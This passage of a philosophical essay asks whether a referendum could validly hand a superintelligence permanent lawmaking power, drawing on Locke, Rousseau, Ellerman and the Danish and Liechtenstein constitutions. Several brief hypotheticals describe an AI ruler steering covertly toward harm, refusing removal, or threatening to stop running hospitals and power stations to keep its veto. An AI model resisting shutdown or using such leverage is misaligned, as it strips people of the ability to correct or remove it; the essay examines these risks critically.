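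Ellerman applies this to contracts. A man can hand over a shovel and take no part in what the next person digs. He cannot hand over himself in the same way, because he still has to decide to do each thing he is told. Slave law showed this when a slave committed a crime, because the law that had treated him as property then held him responsible as a person. So a contract to be a slave promises something that cannot happen. The law can only pretend that it has, and Ellerman calls a legal system that accepted such contracts "a fraud on an institutional scale".

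This argument improves on Locke's in one respect, because it rests on a fact about people that an atheist can accept. It less clearly covers lawmaking. Ellerman is right that a citizen who obeys the superintelligence's tax law is still deciding to obey, and that no vote can relieve her of that decision. But setting a tax rate is not an inner act like believing. Members of parliament already do it for her, and if a superintelligence did it instead, she and her fellow citizens would have stopped setting the rate, so the transfer would take effect by Hutcheson's own test.

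Ellerman also concludes from this argument that the ordinary employment contract is invalid, since an employee cannot hand over responsible action any more than a slave can. He welcomes this result, but most people will reject it, and many will take it as a sign that the argument is flawed. It seems safe to draw the more modest conclusion that no referendum can relieve citizens of responsibility for what they do under orders, and that a clause requiring them to obey the superintelligence without judging its commands would therefore be void.

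### How much absolutism the argument rules out

Locke's contemporaries had another reply, which accepts his theology. Grotius, Pufendorf and the German philosopher G. W. Leibniz all believed that God owns human life and that a people could set up an absolute ruler by agreement. Olsthoorn and Van Apeldoorn (2021), in *The Value of Methodological Pluralism in the Study of Locke on Slavery*, show that these beliefs were consistent, because none of the three thought that an absolute ruler has a right to kill his subjects at will.

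Pufendorf asked who had ever maintained that princes may destroy their people. Rutherforth went further and used Locke's premise to reach the opposite conclusion. He agreed that no man may dispose of his own life as he pleases, and inferred that a master never acquires the right to dispose of a slave's life that way. He concluded that a man can enslave himself by consent, because the contract gives the master only rights the man himself had.

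Locke admits in section 24 that men have sold themselves, but he calls this "drudgery", not slavery, because the master could not kill such a servant and had to free him if he knocked out the servant's eye or tooth. In their earlier article, *This man is my property*, Olsthoorn and van Apeldoorn point out that Grotius's "perfect slavery" was only a right to someone's service for life, which is about what Locke allowed. They conclude that Locke's argument is much weaker than readers have supposed. The only contemporary they find who defended the harsher kind of rule by contract is Hobbes, whose sovereign can put an innocent subject to death without wronging him.

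This is the most damaging objection to using the giver's limit as a ban on superintelligent rule. Rutherforth would say that the referendum was valid and gave the superintelligence everything except a right to kill, enslave or rob the voters.

Locke has a partial answer in his claim that freedom protects life. In section 17, he calls freedom "the fence" to his preservation and reasons that anyone with absolute power over him could kill him at will. Even a ruler with no right to kill could do so if nothing stopped him. Locke therefore says in section 23 that a man cannot part with his freedom from absolute power any more than with his life. But whether people need this freedom to protect their lives depends on the facts. If a superintelligence protected their lives better than their own freedom did, this part of Locke's argument would be much weaker.

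Locke accepts one way of coming under despotic power, forfeiting one's life by unjust aggression. *Inalienable rights* (1969), by B. A. Richards, points out that the eighteenth-century writers who called rights inalienable meant only that nobody can voluntarily relinquish them, not that they have no exceptions. But forfeiture could not give a superintelligence power over a people, because it happens to individual wrongdoers and, as Olsthoorn and Van Apeldoorn note, Locke's conditions for it could never apply to a whole political community.

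### What counts as arbitrary

If the people can give a superintelligence any power except an arbitrary one, a great deal depends on the meaning of "arbitrary". Locke does not use it only for cruelty or caprice. Section 135 limits the legislative to the public good, so that it can never have a right to destroy, enslave or deliberately impoverish its subjects. The next three sections add requirements about how it must rule:

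- It must govern by standing laws that it has made public, and not by "extemporary arbitrary decrees".
- Known and authorized judges must decide people's rights under those laws.
- It may not take anyone's property without consent. For taxes, Locke explains in section 140, this means the consent of the majority, given directly or through representatives.

In section 142, Locke adds that the same laws must apply to rich and poor, courtier and ploughman. He wants standing laws and judges because the law of nature is unwritten, and people misread it through passion or self-interest. He also wants citizens to know their duty and rulers to stay within limits that everyone can see.

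Power can be absolute in Locke's sense without being arbitrary. In his army example in section 139, a sergeant can order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, and a general can have him shot for deserting, but neither can take a penny of his money. The soldier owes blind obedience because the army needs it to protect the commonwealth, and only for that purpose. A superintelligence with the final say on epidemics could likewise close a city at an hour's notice under a published emergency law, but it could not use the closure to redistribute the citizens' savings.

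### A superintelligence that follows published laws

A superintelligence that published all its laws and applied them reliably would have a good claim not to be arbitrary. It could apply each law equally to everyone, give its reasons, and tell any citizen in advance whether a plan was legal. Human judges tire, take bribes and disagree. If standing laws exist to keep passion and interest from distorting people's judgement, a ruler free of both would serve that purpose better than any parliament or court has. If the people also confined the superintelligence to the public good, they would seem to grant it no power that they themselves lacked.

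But this superintelligence also makes the laws. Published laws protect a citizen only if they last long enough to plan by and the lawmaker cannot rewrite them to suit a particular case. A superintelligence could draft, publish and apply a new law in seconds. It could also write laws that looked general but applied to only one person, or give each citizen a separate code for his circumstances, which might be efficient but would break the rule in section 142. The referendum could forbid retroactive laws and require a year's notice of changes, but a ruler with final authority over all laws could repeal those safeguards.

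A citizen with a complaint against the superintelligence would also have nobody to take it to, which is Locke's objection to absolute monarchs. In the chapter on political society in the *Second Treatise of Government*, he says that subjects who accept having courts for every quarrel except those with the king are like people who guard against foxes but think it safe to be eaten by lions.

Defenders of the superintelligence can fairly reply that no court stood above a legislative in Locke's theory either. Locke answers in section 138 that when an assembly dissolves, its members go home and live under the laws they have made, so they have less reason to make bad ones. He thought a permanent assembly or a single ruler more dangerous, because it was likely to develop an interest of its own. A superintelligence would never live as a subject under its own laws. It would pay no taxes and could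 not go to prison, so its position would not give it the assembly member's reason for care, even if its design supplied a better one.

Taxation is a simpler problem. A superintelligence that sets taxes on its own authority takes property without the consent that Locke requires, however fair its rates are. The referendum can't count as consent to all later taxes, because it would then let the superintelligence take property whenever it chose, and Locke asks what property a man has in something "which another may by right take, when he pleases".

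The referendum as first described fails Locke's test because it lets the superintelligence tax at will and change every rule that limits it. A redrafted version might pass if it required an elected assembly to approve taxes, let independent courts hear complaints, and barred the superintelligence from altering the rules that set up the assembly or the courts. Locke's limit on what a people can give would then not prevent them from making the grant permanent. But the superintelligence would no longer have final authority over all laws, and the arrangement would be closer to the limited version.

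Making the grant of power revocable does not answer Locke's objection, which is to the kind of power the ruler receives. A people that has no arbitrary power cannot give it to a ruler, even for a week. For Mill, in contrast, the answer depends mostly on whether the people can withdraw.

### Whether benevolence is enough

Some people would prefer a benevolent superintelligence with no legal limits, because a law that is right in most cases still does harm in a few, and a ruler wise enough to recognize those cases should be free to make exceptions. Locke himself lets an executive act for the public good where the law makes no provision. If citizens could also verify that the superintelligence would always act in their interest, they would have an assurance that no king's subjects ever had.

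Locke replies in section 137 that a man who commands 100,000 others does not have a better will because his force is 100,000 times greater. If citizens could verify that a superintelligence had a better will, that would answer him, but only for the system they had examined. Locke's chapter on political society describes early peoples who trusted one excellent man and took no precautions. The custom of deferring to him outlived him, and some of his successors were much worse. A superintelligence would not die, but its developers might retrain or replace it, and a people that had given up legal limits on its rule would be trusting every later version as well.

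But Locke's argument doesn't ultimately depend on this risk. A perfectly benevolent superintelligence could govern well for centuries and still have no right to arbitrary power. Its subjects might be wise to follow its advice, but they would not owe it obedience on the ground that they had given it that power. This argument will satisfy people who accept that our lives are not ours to give. People who reject that premise still have a good argument against the superintelligence's claim to such power on behalf of everyone who voted no, but a weaker one on behalf of those who voted yes.

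### Denmark, 1660 to 1665

Denmark came close to making the grant Locke thought impossible. Until 1660 its crown was elective, and the nobles of the Council of the Realm made each new king sign a charter that limited his power. Frederik III signed a strict one in 1648. In 1658 he lost the provinces east of the Sound to Sweden, which then laid a long siege to Copenhagen. The war left the state nearly bankrupt, so in September 1660 the king called the nobles, clergy and townsmen to Copenhagen to agree on new taxes.

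The nobles tried to keep their exemptions. The clergy and townsmen responded by proposing to make the crown hereditary, which would take away the nobles' main hold over the king. The Council resisted until Frederik shut the city gates and put the garrison on alert. On 13 October the estates offered him the hereditary crown. Within days they also returned his cancelled charter and left the constitution for him to settle. In January 1661 he circulated a document acknowledging him as absolute ruler for them to sign one by one.

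Frederik signed the resulting constitution, the King's Law, in November 1665. Its Latin name, *lex regia*, was also the name of the Roman grant. It placed the king above all human laws, with no judge over him but God, and let him make or repeal any law except the King's Law itself. The crown did not publish it until 1709, so most Danes could not have read it before then.

The consent is doubtful because the gates were closed and the king had not summoned the peasants, who were most of the population. If every Dane had signed freely, Locke would accept the hereditary crown, since he lets a people give lawmaking to one man and his heirs. But he would still reject the clause that placed the king above all human laws, because no Dane had such a power over himself or his neighbours. Pufendorf would answer that the Danes had never meant to let the king murder them, and the kings mostly behaved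 as if he was right.

Denmark even had good standing laws. Christian V issued a national code in 1683. Robert Molesworth, an English envoy who detested Danish absolutism, praised it in *An Account of Denmark* (1694) as just, brief and clear. He also noted that the king kept the right to explain and change it. The king was thus in much the same position as a superintelligence that follows its own published laws. Two of Locke's complaints would apply to him, since he taxed without the estates, which never met again, and no court could rule against him.

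The danger became plain under Christian VII, who was mentally ill. In 1771 he gave his doctor, Johann Friedrich Struensee, authority to issue orders with the same force as his own. Struensee issued more than a thousand cabinet orders in under ten months. He had already abolished censorship, and many of the orders were humane, but they were the extemporary decrees that Locke warned against, from a man whom nobody in 1660 had agreed to obey. His enemies had no lawful way to remove him, so they got the king to sign an arrest order during the night after a masked ball. Struensee was executed within four months.

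## Locke: the right to judge and remove rulers

The King's Law gave the Danes no lawful way to remove a bad ruler or his favourite. Locke thought that a people always keeps the right to remove a bad ruler, whatever its constitution says. His third argument, the right to judge, is that a people cannot give up the right to decide whether its rulers have broken their trust. This applies even to rulers who hold power rightfully, so it would apply to a superintelligence that the people had appointed and bound by standing laws.

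### Government as a trust

In English law, a trustee holds property for someone else's benefit. Suppose a woman leaves money for her grandson's education and names his uncle as trustee. The uncle controls the money but has to spend it on the boy's education, and if he loses the position, he loses nothing of his own. A contract, by contrast, usually gives each side rights of its own. A tenant with a five-year lease may stay for five years, even if the owner finds a tenant she prefers.

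Locke treats rulers as trustees. In section 149 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, he calls the legislature "only a Fiduciary Power to act for certain ends". The people gave it this power and should also benefit from it. Some people complained that subjects who limit their king's discretion by law are encroaching on his rights. That complaint would be stronger if the king held his power by contract rather than in trust. Locke replies in section 163 that the subjects have taken nothing that belonged to the king, because nobody in government can have a right to use power for anything except the public good.

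In section 171 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke says that political power comes from a compact, by which he means one among the members of the society. Hobbes held a similar view and inferred that a sovereign who has promised his subjects nothing cannot forfeit his power. That inference doesn't work for a trust. An uncle who manages a boy's money in trust may never have promised the boy anything, but he still loses his right to manage it if he spends it on himself. A superintelligence that had made no promises to the voters could lose its authority in the same way.

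The argument of section 149 has four steps:

1. The people give the legislative its power for a purpose, which is to preserve them and what they own.
2. That purpose limits the power.
3. A legislative that plainly neglects or opposes the purpose forfeits the power, which returns to the people.
4. The people therefore always keep a supreme power to remove or alter the legislative.

A people may use the power in the fourth step only to remedy a breach of trust. Locke expects subjects to put up with serious mistakes and many bad laws. But somebody has to decide when mistakes have become a breach, and the four steps do not yet establish who.

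### Who decides that a ruler has broken the trust

If the uncle and the boy's mother disagree about the racehorses, a court can decide between them. Locke says in section 168 that no court can judge between a people and its legislative. He answers in section 240 that "the People shall be Judge", because whoever appoints a trustee or deputy must still have the power to discard him when he fails.

If the rulers reject this judge, the people can only "appeal to Heaven". Locke takes the idea from the biblical story of Jephthah, who called on God to judge between Israel and the Ammonites and then led his army into battle. Such an appeal is armed resistance by people who believe they are in the right and will answer to God if they are wrong.

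Locke admits in section 168 that a constitution may give the people no power to pass a binding verdict on their rulers. But he says they still have the right to judge them under a law that is older than any constitution and overrides it, and "this Judgment they cannot part with". A referendum therefore cannot abolish the right, just as two companies cannot repeal a statute by signing a contract.

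Locke gives two reasons why people cannot give up the right to judge their rulers, and neither is quite enough for a secular reader. Section 168 relies on the principle that no one can give away more power than he has, which Locke bases on God's ownership of human life. Section 240 depends only on what it means to appoint a deputy, but a defender of the referendum could reply that the voters meant to give the power away for good, as the woman does when she sells her house, and were not appointing a deputy.

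A better secular argument starts from the conclusion that a majority cannot give a ruler arbitrary power over the minority. If the ruler alone decides whether it has stayed within its limits, those limits don't constrain it, and its power is arbitrary. So the majority cannot make the ruler the final judge of its own conduct.

The voters might give the job of judging the ruler to someone else, such as a constitutional court or a second AI that audits the first. This would be sensible, and nothing in Locke forbids it. But the court or auditor would be another trustee, which might also fail or come under the ruler's control, and a third body appointed to watch it would have the same problem. The final judge therefore has to be the people, because they do not hold the power on anyone else's behalf.

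Locke's critics objected that a right to remove rulers would lead to constant rebellion. He answers in sections 223 to 230 that people are slow to abandon a government they are used to, and that they rise only after "a long train of Abuses" has made the rulers' purpose obvious. He compares the people to passengers whose captain keeps turning back towards Algiers, where pirates held many Englishmen as slaves. Storms and leaks may force the ship onto other courses for a while, but the passengers can tell where he is taking them.

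This is a good answer to the worry about too much rebellion, but a superintelligence raises the opposite worry. It might steer toward Algiers so cleverly that no passenger noticed, or follow a safe course that looked like the way to Algiers to anyone who could not read the chart. Locke was optimistic, even about kings, in thinking that a governor who really meant well could not fail to make his people see and feel it.

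### Whether power returns while the government lasts

The last section of the *Second Treatise*, section 243, seems to contradict section 149, where Locke says that the people always keep a supreme power over the legislative. In section 243 he says that once a society has placed the legislative in an assembly and its successors, the legislative "can never revert to the People whilst that Government lasts", because the people have given up their political power and cannot resume it.

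The simplest way to reconcile the two passages is to ask when a government ends. Locke admits at the close of section 149 that the people's power "can never take place till the Government be dissolved", and he explains in section 221 that a government dissolves when it acts against its trust. In section 243 itself, he lists forfeiture as one way that power returns. On this reading, the people have no power over a government until it breaks its trust, and then they recover all of it.

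The people also judge whether the trust has been broken, so they could end any government by alleging a breach. Locke can still hold that the breach must be real, because their judgement may be wrong. A people that alleged a breach because it was bored with its rulers would be doing wrong, even though nobody on earth could overrule it.

Another solution is to separate the power to make laws from the power to remove lawmakers. The people might give up the first and keep the second, just as members of a tennis club who elect a committee can no longer set the fees themselves but can still vote the committee out. This explains how Locke can call both the people and the legislative supreme. However, club members can usually dismiss their committee whenever they like, and Locke denies the people any such standing power at the end of section 149. The two solutions are compatible only if the people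 cannot use their power to remove lawmakers until there is a breach.

Section 243 is also a default rule, binding a people that has set no time limit on its grant of power. If the grant was for a fixed period, power returns to the people when that period ends, whether or not anyone has misbehaved. Locke thus lets the people decide how much control to reserve, above a minimum that they cannot give up.

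### How much a people can still grant

That minimum still allows a people to grant a ruler very wide power. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke describes prerogative as a power to act for the public good without the law's direction, and sometimes against the law. A magistrate may, for example, pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. Locke thinks the earliest governments governed almost entirely by prerogative, and he says a good prince "cannot have too much" of it. A people could therefore give a superintelligence wide discretion in emergencies, with no end date, provided that it held this discretion for their good and they could judge its use.

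The referendum described at the start makes the grant irrevocable, so no later vote could change the arrangement. If this clause only prevents citizens from dismissing a superintelligence that is keeping its trust, section 243 seems to allow it. If it also prevents them from dismissing one that has broken its trust, or lets the superintelligence decide whether it has, the clause is void to that extent. The rest of the grant might survive, as a lease can survive when a court strikes out one illegal term. Citizens could then validly vote that the superintelligence had broken its trust, and officials who ignored that vote because of the clause would be acting without authority.

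Locke's permanent grant therefore falls between delegation and alienation. The people cannot direct the ruler or dismiss it at will, as they could a delegate, but they have the right to reclaim the power if the ruler abuses it. The revocable version of the referendum gives citizens more control, because they could dismiss the superintelligence without accusing it of anything. This would help when a breach is hard to prove.

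### When the right to remove comes too late

Locke knew that rulers can make a people's rights useless. In section 220, he argues that telling people they may set up a new legislative once oppression or trickery has destroyed the old one amounts to telling them to become slaves first and look after their liberty afterwards. He calls this "rather Mockery than Relief" and concludes that people have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it.

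Locke worried less about whether an oppressed people would get the chance to escape. They look for an opportunity, he says in section 224, and "the change, weakness, and accidents of humane affairs" usually provide one before long. This was a fair generalization about kings. Kings die, and their heirs may be children or incompetent. Kings also need thousands of soldiers, clerks and tax collectors, who are subjects themselves and may stop obeying. A superintelligence would not grow old, and if it ran the police, the power stations and the banks directly, it would need very few people to carry out its orders.

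Locke discusses people who have no way to resist. In section 176 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, he imagines that a robber has forced a man to sign away his estate and that the man cannot get to a court. The man can only be patient, but his son or grandson may renew the claim until one of them recovers the estate. A conquered people may likewise renew its appeal to heaven in each generation.

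A right that nobody can enforce still has value. It means that citizens have no duty to obey, and it gives an engineer or a police officer a reason to refuse to help. If a chance comes, the people can act at once without having to establish a new claim, as the French government did in 1944. But France had Allied armies to drive the occupiers out. If a superintelligence governed every country, there would be no outside power to remove it, and the people's descendants might renew their claim forever without result.

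Section 149 could support a stronger conclusion, that effective revocability, the people's actual ability to take power back, is a condition of a valid grant and not just a wise precaution. Locke says there that nobody can deliver up his preservation, "or consequently the means of it", to another's absolute will. If the ability to remove a ruler is among the means by which a people preserves itself, then a people cannot give that ability away. A grant that made a superintelligence impossible to remove would then be void, even if its text said that the citizens could revoke it at any time.

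This goes somewhat further than Locke did. He accepted kings who commanded all the force of the commonwealth, and he never suggested that a king lost his title by becoming difficult to overthrow. But every king he had in mind could be overthrown, so he had no reason to distinguish the right to remove a king from the ability to do it. His argument that people must be able to act before it is too late would do little to protect them if they could lawfully agree to an arrangement under which it is always too late to act.

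Section 207 supports this emphasis on acting early. Locke says there that a traveller may kill a highwayman who demands his nearly empty purse at sword point. But the traveller may not even hurt a man who refuses to return a hundred pounds left in his keeping and draws his sword only if the traveller tries to take it back. The traveller can recover the hundred pounds later at law, but no court could bring him back to life if the highwayman killed him. The comparison is imperfect, because a superintelligence that accepts power in a fair referendum has not attacked anyone. Locke's argument gives citizens a reason to refuse a grant of power that they could never correct, but it does not entitle them to use force against a system that is obeying the law.

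### Whether people could take power back from AI

Suppose the revocable version passes, and forty years later citizens vote by a clear majority to dismiss the superintelligence. For the vote to take effect, someone the superintelligence does not control has to count it. The police have to follow the new government's orders, and the superintelligence has to stop governing, either voluntarily or because somebody forces it to. The new government also needs people who can run a health service and an electricity grid the next morning.

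If the superintelligence were designed to comply with its own removal, the people's right to remove it would be effective for as long as the design held. But their power would then depend on the system they were trying to dismiss. Human governments also depend on compliance, but from many officials who can disagree with each other. A single system, or many copies of it, would more probably comply or refuse as a whole.

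In 2026, some writers on handover thought it might be temporary, because the AIs in charge might return decisions to humans. They concluded that countries should not dismantle their own decision-making institutions in the meantime. This is good advice, but the AIs would return decisions only if they chose to. Rulers who give back power when they think best may be excellent trustees, yet Locke's right to remove rulers exists for the case in which they refuse.

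Others in the same debate reply that keeping the institutions is not enough, because the people in them would lose the ability to govern. After a handover, humans would mostly answer the AIs' questions and review their proposals. A minister who has only ever reviewed budgets is much less able to judge an AI's budget than one who has written ten. The hardest decisions, which are the ones that teach judgement, would probably go to the AI first because they take the most time and effort. The loss would be hard to notice, because the reviews could still sound competent. A successful handover might make matters worse, since no failure would reveal what people had forgotten, and training them to do work that AI did better would look like a waste of money.

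This prediction is plausible, but it is based on how people learn skills, not on a finding about any government. People can relearn what they have forgotten, and new states have built civil services from very little, usually with time and foreign help. A country that had just dismissed the superintelligence running everything might have neither. To keep removal possible, a grant of power would have to require humans to keep doing some of the governing. It might leave certain towns under human administration or require each ministry to make its own decisions for a month every year. How much practice would be enough is an open question.

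Rousseau wanted the people to meet in assemblies on fixed dates that no ruler could cancel, which would at least keep them in the habit of judging their rulers. Locke left the people to judge when they felt wronged, which is a weaker safeguard against a ruler that might keep them comfortable while they forgot how to manage without it.

### Liechtenstein

Liechtenstein, a principality of about 40,000 people between Switzerland and Austria, has a prince who can override its voters and a procedure by which they can abolish his office. Under Articles 9 and 65 of the constitution (in English in the Constitute Project's *Liechtenstein 1921 (rev. 2020)*), no law is valid without the prince's assent, even if voters have approved it in a referendum, and he can refuse a law by leaving it unsigned for six months.

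Voters have twice backed the arrangement. In 2003 they voted on the prince's proposed constitutional reform, which kept his veto, and on a rival proposal to restrict his powers. The Princely House of Liechtenstein reports in *The Liechtenstein Constitution* that 64.3 per cent voted for the prince's reform and 16.6 per cent for the rival one, on a turnout of 87.7 per cent. In July 2012, 76 per cent rejected a proposal to stop the prince from vetoing referendum results, according to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2013*.

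The veto is still in use. In September 2026 parliament narrowly passed a law that would have allowed abortion within a time limit, and decided by 13 votes to 12 not to hold a referendum on it. Hereditary Prince Alois, who governs as regent for his father, vetoed the law in October, the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress reports in *Erbprinz-Veto*. It was his first veto in 22 years as regent (Madsen, *For første gang*, 2026). Threatening a veto can have the same effect as using it, so that figure understates the veto's influence. Alois had announced in June that he would block the change even if voters approved it (Kathpress, *Liechtenstein*), and he had made a similar threat before a referendum on abortion in 2011.

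Locke would not object to the veto itself. He lets a people give one man a share in making laws, and the English king had a veto too. He would ask whether the people could remove the prince if he abused it, and Article 113 lets them do so. Any 1,500 citizens, about one in thirteen of those registered to vote in 2012, can start an initiative to abolish the monarchy. If voters accept it, parliament drafts a republican constitution and puts it to a second referendum one to two years later. The prince may offer his own draft, but he cannot veto the result. Article 10 also prevents him from using emergency decrees to limit the procedure.

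Article 13ter lets the same number of citizens force a vote of no confidence in the prince, but it leaves the ruling family to judge its own member. If the vote passes, the matter goes to the prince for consideration under the dynasty's own law, and he has six months to tell parliament the decision. The equivalent for a superintelligence would be a vote of no confidence that its developer could consider and then reject. If Article 13ter were the voters' only remedy, it would not satisfy section 240, where the people themselves are the judge.

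The right to abolish the monarchy also seems effective. The Constitute Project's text allows no armed units except the police outside an emergency, and the state cannot raise taxes without parliament's approval. A prince who lost the vote and refused to go would have few ways to stay in power.

But voters who object only to the veto cannot abolish it by themselves, because an ordinary constitutional amendment needs the prince's assent. To be sure of removing it, they would have to use their right to abolish the monarchy. Freedom House reports that Alois also threatened in 2012 to abdicate if the proposal passed, so people who voted against the veto risked losing him too. A prince is entitled to resign, and Liechtenstein could manage without him. If a superintelligence that ran a country's hospitals and power stations threatened to stop work unless it kept its veto, voters would be much less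 free to refuse.

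## Rousseau: why a people cannot hand over its will

Locke lets a people appoint a permanent lawmaker if it rules by standing laws and the people can remove it for breaking their trust. Rousseau does not, because he argues that a people can hand over power but not its will, and that making laws is an act of will. He uses "sovereign" to mean the whole body of citizens acting as lawmaker, never a king or a parliament. He uses "general will" to mean that body's will for its common good, which it expresses in laws that apply to everyone.

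### The reply to Grotius

Grotius had argued that a people can submit to a king because a man can sell himself to a master. In the chapter "Slavery" of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau first objects that a man who sells himself at least gets his keep, whereas a king gets his own keep from his subjects. To the reply that the king gives them peace, Rousseau answers that dungeons are peaceful too, as was the cave where the Greeks waited for the Cyclops to eat them. He concludes that only a people of madmen would give itself away for nothing, and that madness creates no right.

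This objection is weaker against a superintelligence than against an eighteenth-century king. A superintelligence might run the farms and cure diseases, so that its subjects lived off its work. Voters would not be mad to want that exchange.

Rousseau has two better arguments in the same chapter. One is that to renounce liberty is to renounce being a man, because a person's acts have no moral quality unless he is free. Locke thought that a man cannot give away his life because it belongs to God. Rousseau does not need that premise. He thinks that our liberty belongs to us, but that we cannot be moral agents without it. However, his argument applies only to someone who gives up all his liberty, and a citizen ruled by a superintelligence might keep most of hers.

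Rousseau's other argument is that a contract of total submission cannot bind the master. If a master may take everything his slave has, he may also take back whatever he promised in return. Suppose the referendum promised every household an income in exchange for giving the superintelligence final authority over all laws. The superintelligence could abolish the income the next day without breaking the agreement, because the agreement gave it the right to change any law. Households would depend on its goodwill as much as they would without the promise.

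That is a sound objection to an unlimited grant made as an exchange. It doesn't apply to the limited version of the referendum, which gives the superintelligence the final say only on certain laws, because citizens would keep rights against it. It also doesn't apply to a grant in trust, since a trustee gives nothing in return for his power. To rule out these two kinds of grant, Rousseau has to argue from what a people is.

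### Why the sovereign cannot bind itself

In the chapter *The Sovereign*, Rousseau describes the social contract as an agreement between each person and the whole body. Every citizen is then both a member of the sovereign and a subject. When citizens vote for a speed limit, they act as members of the sovereign, and the limit binds them as subjects when they drive. The sovereign has only one capacity, so a law that it could not break would be like a man's promise to himself to stop smoking. He can release himself whenever he likes, because nobody else has a right to hold him to it. Rousseau concludes that no fundamental law can bind the body of the people, "not even the social contract itself".

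Rousseau accepts that a people may abolish its best laws. If it chooses to harm itself, he asks, who has a right to stop it? So he would let voters make a foolish choice, but he objects to a clause that stops them from choosing again.

Supporters of the referendum could reply that the people would be making an agreement with the superintelligence, a separate party, rather than a promise to itself. Rousseau admits that a people can bind itself to outsiders, by treaty for example. But he says it cannot agree to anything that contradicts the act that made it a people, such as alienating part of itself or submitting to another sovereign. That would be "self-annihilation", which would leave no people to be bound by the agreement.

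Rousseau adds a practical reason in *That the Institution of Government Is Not a Contract*. A people and its ruler would have no judge above them, so whichever side had the force would decide what their contract required. He compares this to giving a man everything you own on condition that he gives back as much as he pleases.

This position raises a puzzle, because a sovereign bound by no law turns out to be unable to bind itself. *Courts, Constitutions, and Commitments* (2005) discusses the general form of the puzzle. A being that can do any act can limit itself, since that is an act, but afterward there are acts it can no longer do. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart offered two ways out, both of which he thought coherent. A parliament may be able to pass any law at every moment of its existence, in which case it can never bind its successors, or it may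 be able to use its full power once to limit that power permanently.

Bacon's Parliament could limit its own power by abolishing all later Parliaments. Rousseau assumes that a people cannot do this. Logic alone cannot prove him right, so he needs a reason why the power to make laws must stay with the present people.

### Will, promises and obedience

His reason is in *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable*, where he makes three claims in quick succession:

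- Nobody else can exercise the people's will. Power can pass from one person to another, "but not the will".
- A will cannot bind itself for the future. The people can say that it wants what a certain man wants today, but not that it will want whatever he wants tomorrow.
- A people that promises simply to obey dissolves itself, because once it has a master there is no sovereign.

A private case illustrates the first claim. The woman who moved abroad can authorize her brother to choose her tenants, and his choice will bind her. But if she wanted a nurse and he picked a student, no document can make it true that she wanted the student. Rousseau also argues that a ruler's private will tends towards partiality and the general will towards equality, so the two could agree permanently only by chance. Even if someone could build an AI that agreed with the general will by design, its decisions would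 match the people's will without being acts of it.

The dissolution of the people follows from Rousseau's idea of a people as a body with a will of its own, together with his claim that nobody else can exercise that will. If the citizens stop deciding anything together, and nobody can do it for them, no general will is left, only individuals who live under the same master. On this reading, a people dissolves itself by keeping its promise to obey, not merely by making it. Rousseau writes as if the dissolution followed from the people's inability to bind its future will, but if the promise has no binding force, the people can ignore it and carry on as before.

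The other two claims therefore do not depend on the claim about the future. This helps Rousseau, because the claim about the future is by far the easiest of the three to attack.

The claim about dissolution is true partly by definition. The Danes kept their language and their courts after they accepted an absolute king in 1660, and in 1849 a new constitution gave them an elected parliament. Rousseau would have to say that between those dates they were a nation but not a people in his sense.

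But his definition affects the duty to obey. A citizen who loses a vote normally has to accept the result because he belongs to a body that decides by majority. If the vote dissolves that body, its authority over him ends too. Rousseau says that a people which bound itself to obey a master would return to "absolute liberty", meaning that its members would owe the master nothing. Neither the one voter in five who opposed the superintelligence nor the other four would have a duty to obey it.

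In *How to Check the Usurpations of Government*, Rousseau allows the citizens to break the social contract if they all agree, so a four-fifths vote would not be enough. Even a unanimous vote would only release them from their duties to one another, and would not create a duty to the superintelligence.

### When silence counts as consent

At the end of the chapter on inalienability, Rousseau concedes that a ruler's commands can pass for the general will as long as the people is free to oppose them and does not. He explains why in *The Death of the Body Politic*. Yesterday's law does not bind today, but if the people could repeal a law and does not, Rousseau takes this as tacit consent. Old laws deserve respect, he argues, because the people has had so many chances to repeal them.

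This concession could save the revocable version of the referendum. If citizens were really free to dismiss the superintelligence and chose not to, its laws might count as theirs. Rousseau warns of rulers who prevent people from objecting and then benefit from their silence. He mentions the decemvirs, a board of ten whom the Romans elected for one year and kept for a second, and who then tried to hold on to power by forbidding the popular assemblies to meet. He proposes regular assemblies that open with two separate votes, which nobody may suppress, on whether to keep the present form of government and whether to leave it in the same hands.

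The citizens would also need to be free to oppose particular commands, but the revocable version only lets them end the whole arrangement. A country that relied on its superintelligence for electricity and medicine might put up with a hundred bad laws before doing that. Its silence would show that it preferred keeping the arrangement to ending it, which is much less than consent to each law. A power to strike down single laws by referendum would largely fix this.

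A people's silence can hardly count as consent to laws that nobody has read. Rousseau wanted Poland to have just three codes of law, as short and clear as possible, and to teach them in every secondary school. A superintelligence might issue thousands of rules a week, and the people might never hear of most of them.

### Ulysses and the mast

Rousseau's claim that a will cannot bind itself for the future looks false, because people bind themselves when they take out mortgages, marry or join armies. Philosophers' usual example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens but knew their song would make him swim to his death. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them not to release him, however much he begged, until the ship had passed the island.

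The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example of self-binding. In his 2000 chapter *Ulysses Revisited*, he explains that people bind themselves to guard against passion and changes in what they want. They remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or avoid finding out that it exists. A gambler who leaves his bank card at home removes an option, as Ulysses did.

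Rousseau could reply that the ropes bound only Ulysses' body. When he heard the Sirens' song, he wanted to be free and begged his men to untie him. This fits Rousseau's claim that one can hand over power but not will. Similarly, a soldier who enlists for five years promises to obey his officers, but nobody expects him to want what they order.

This makes Rousseau's sentence defensible but less useful. Supporters of the referendum only need future citizens to obey the superintelligence, not to want whatever it wants, and people can promise to obey. So the claim about the future does not logically rule out the referendum.

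Ulysses is a poor model for a people that authorizes a superintelligence to rule it. He was tied up for only a few hours, had given his crew one exact instruction, and had good reason to trust his earlier judgement over his later one. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. That is fairly easy in the story, because the Sirens' song drives men to their deaths. If citizens wanted to dismiss a superintelligence forty years after the referendum, their judgement might be impaired, but they might also have learned something the original voters did not know.

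Elster came to doubt his comparison of constitutions to Ulysses's ropes. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with the remark that in politics people never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster thinks this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and he points out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. The referendum fits Seip's remark. A clause that forbids a second vote is there to bind the people who voted no and anyone who later joins them, since those who vote yes and never change their minds don't need it.

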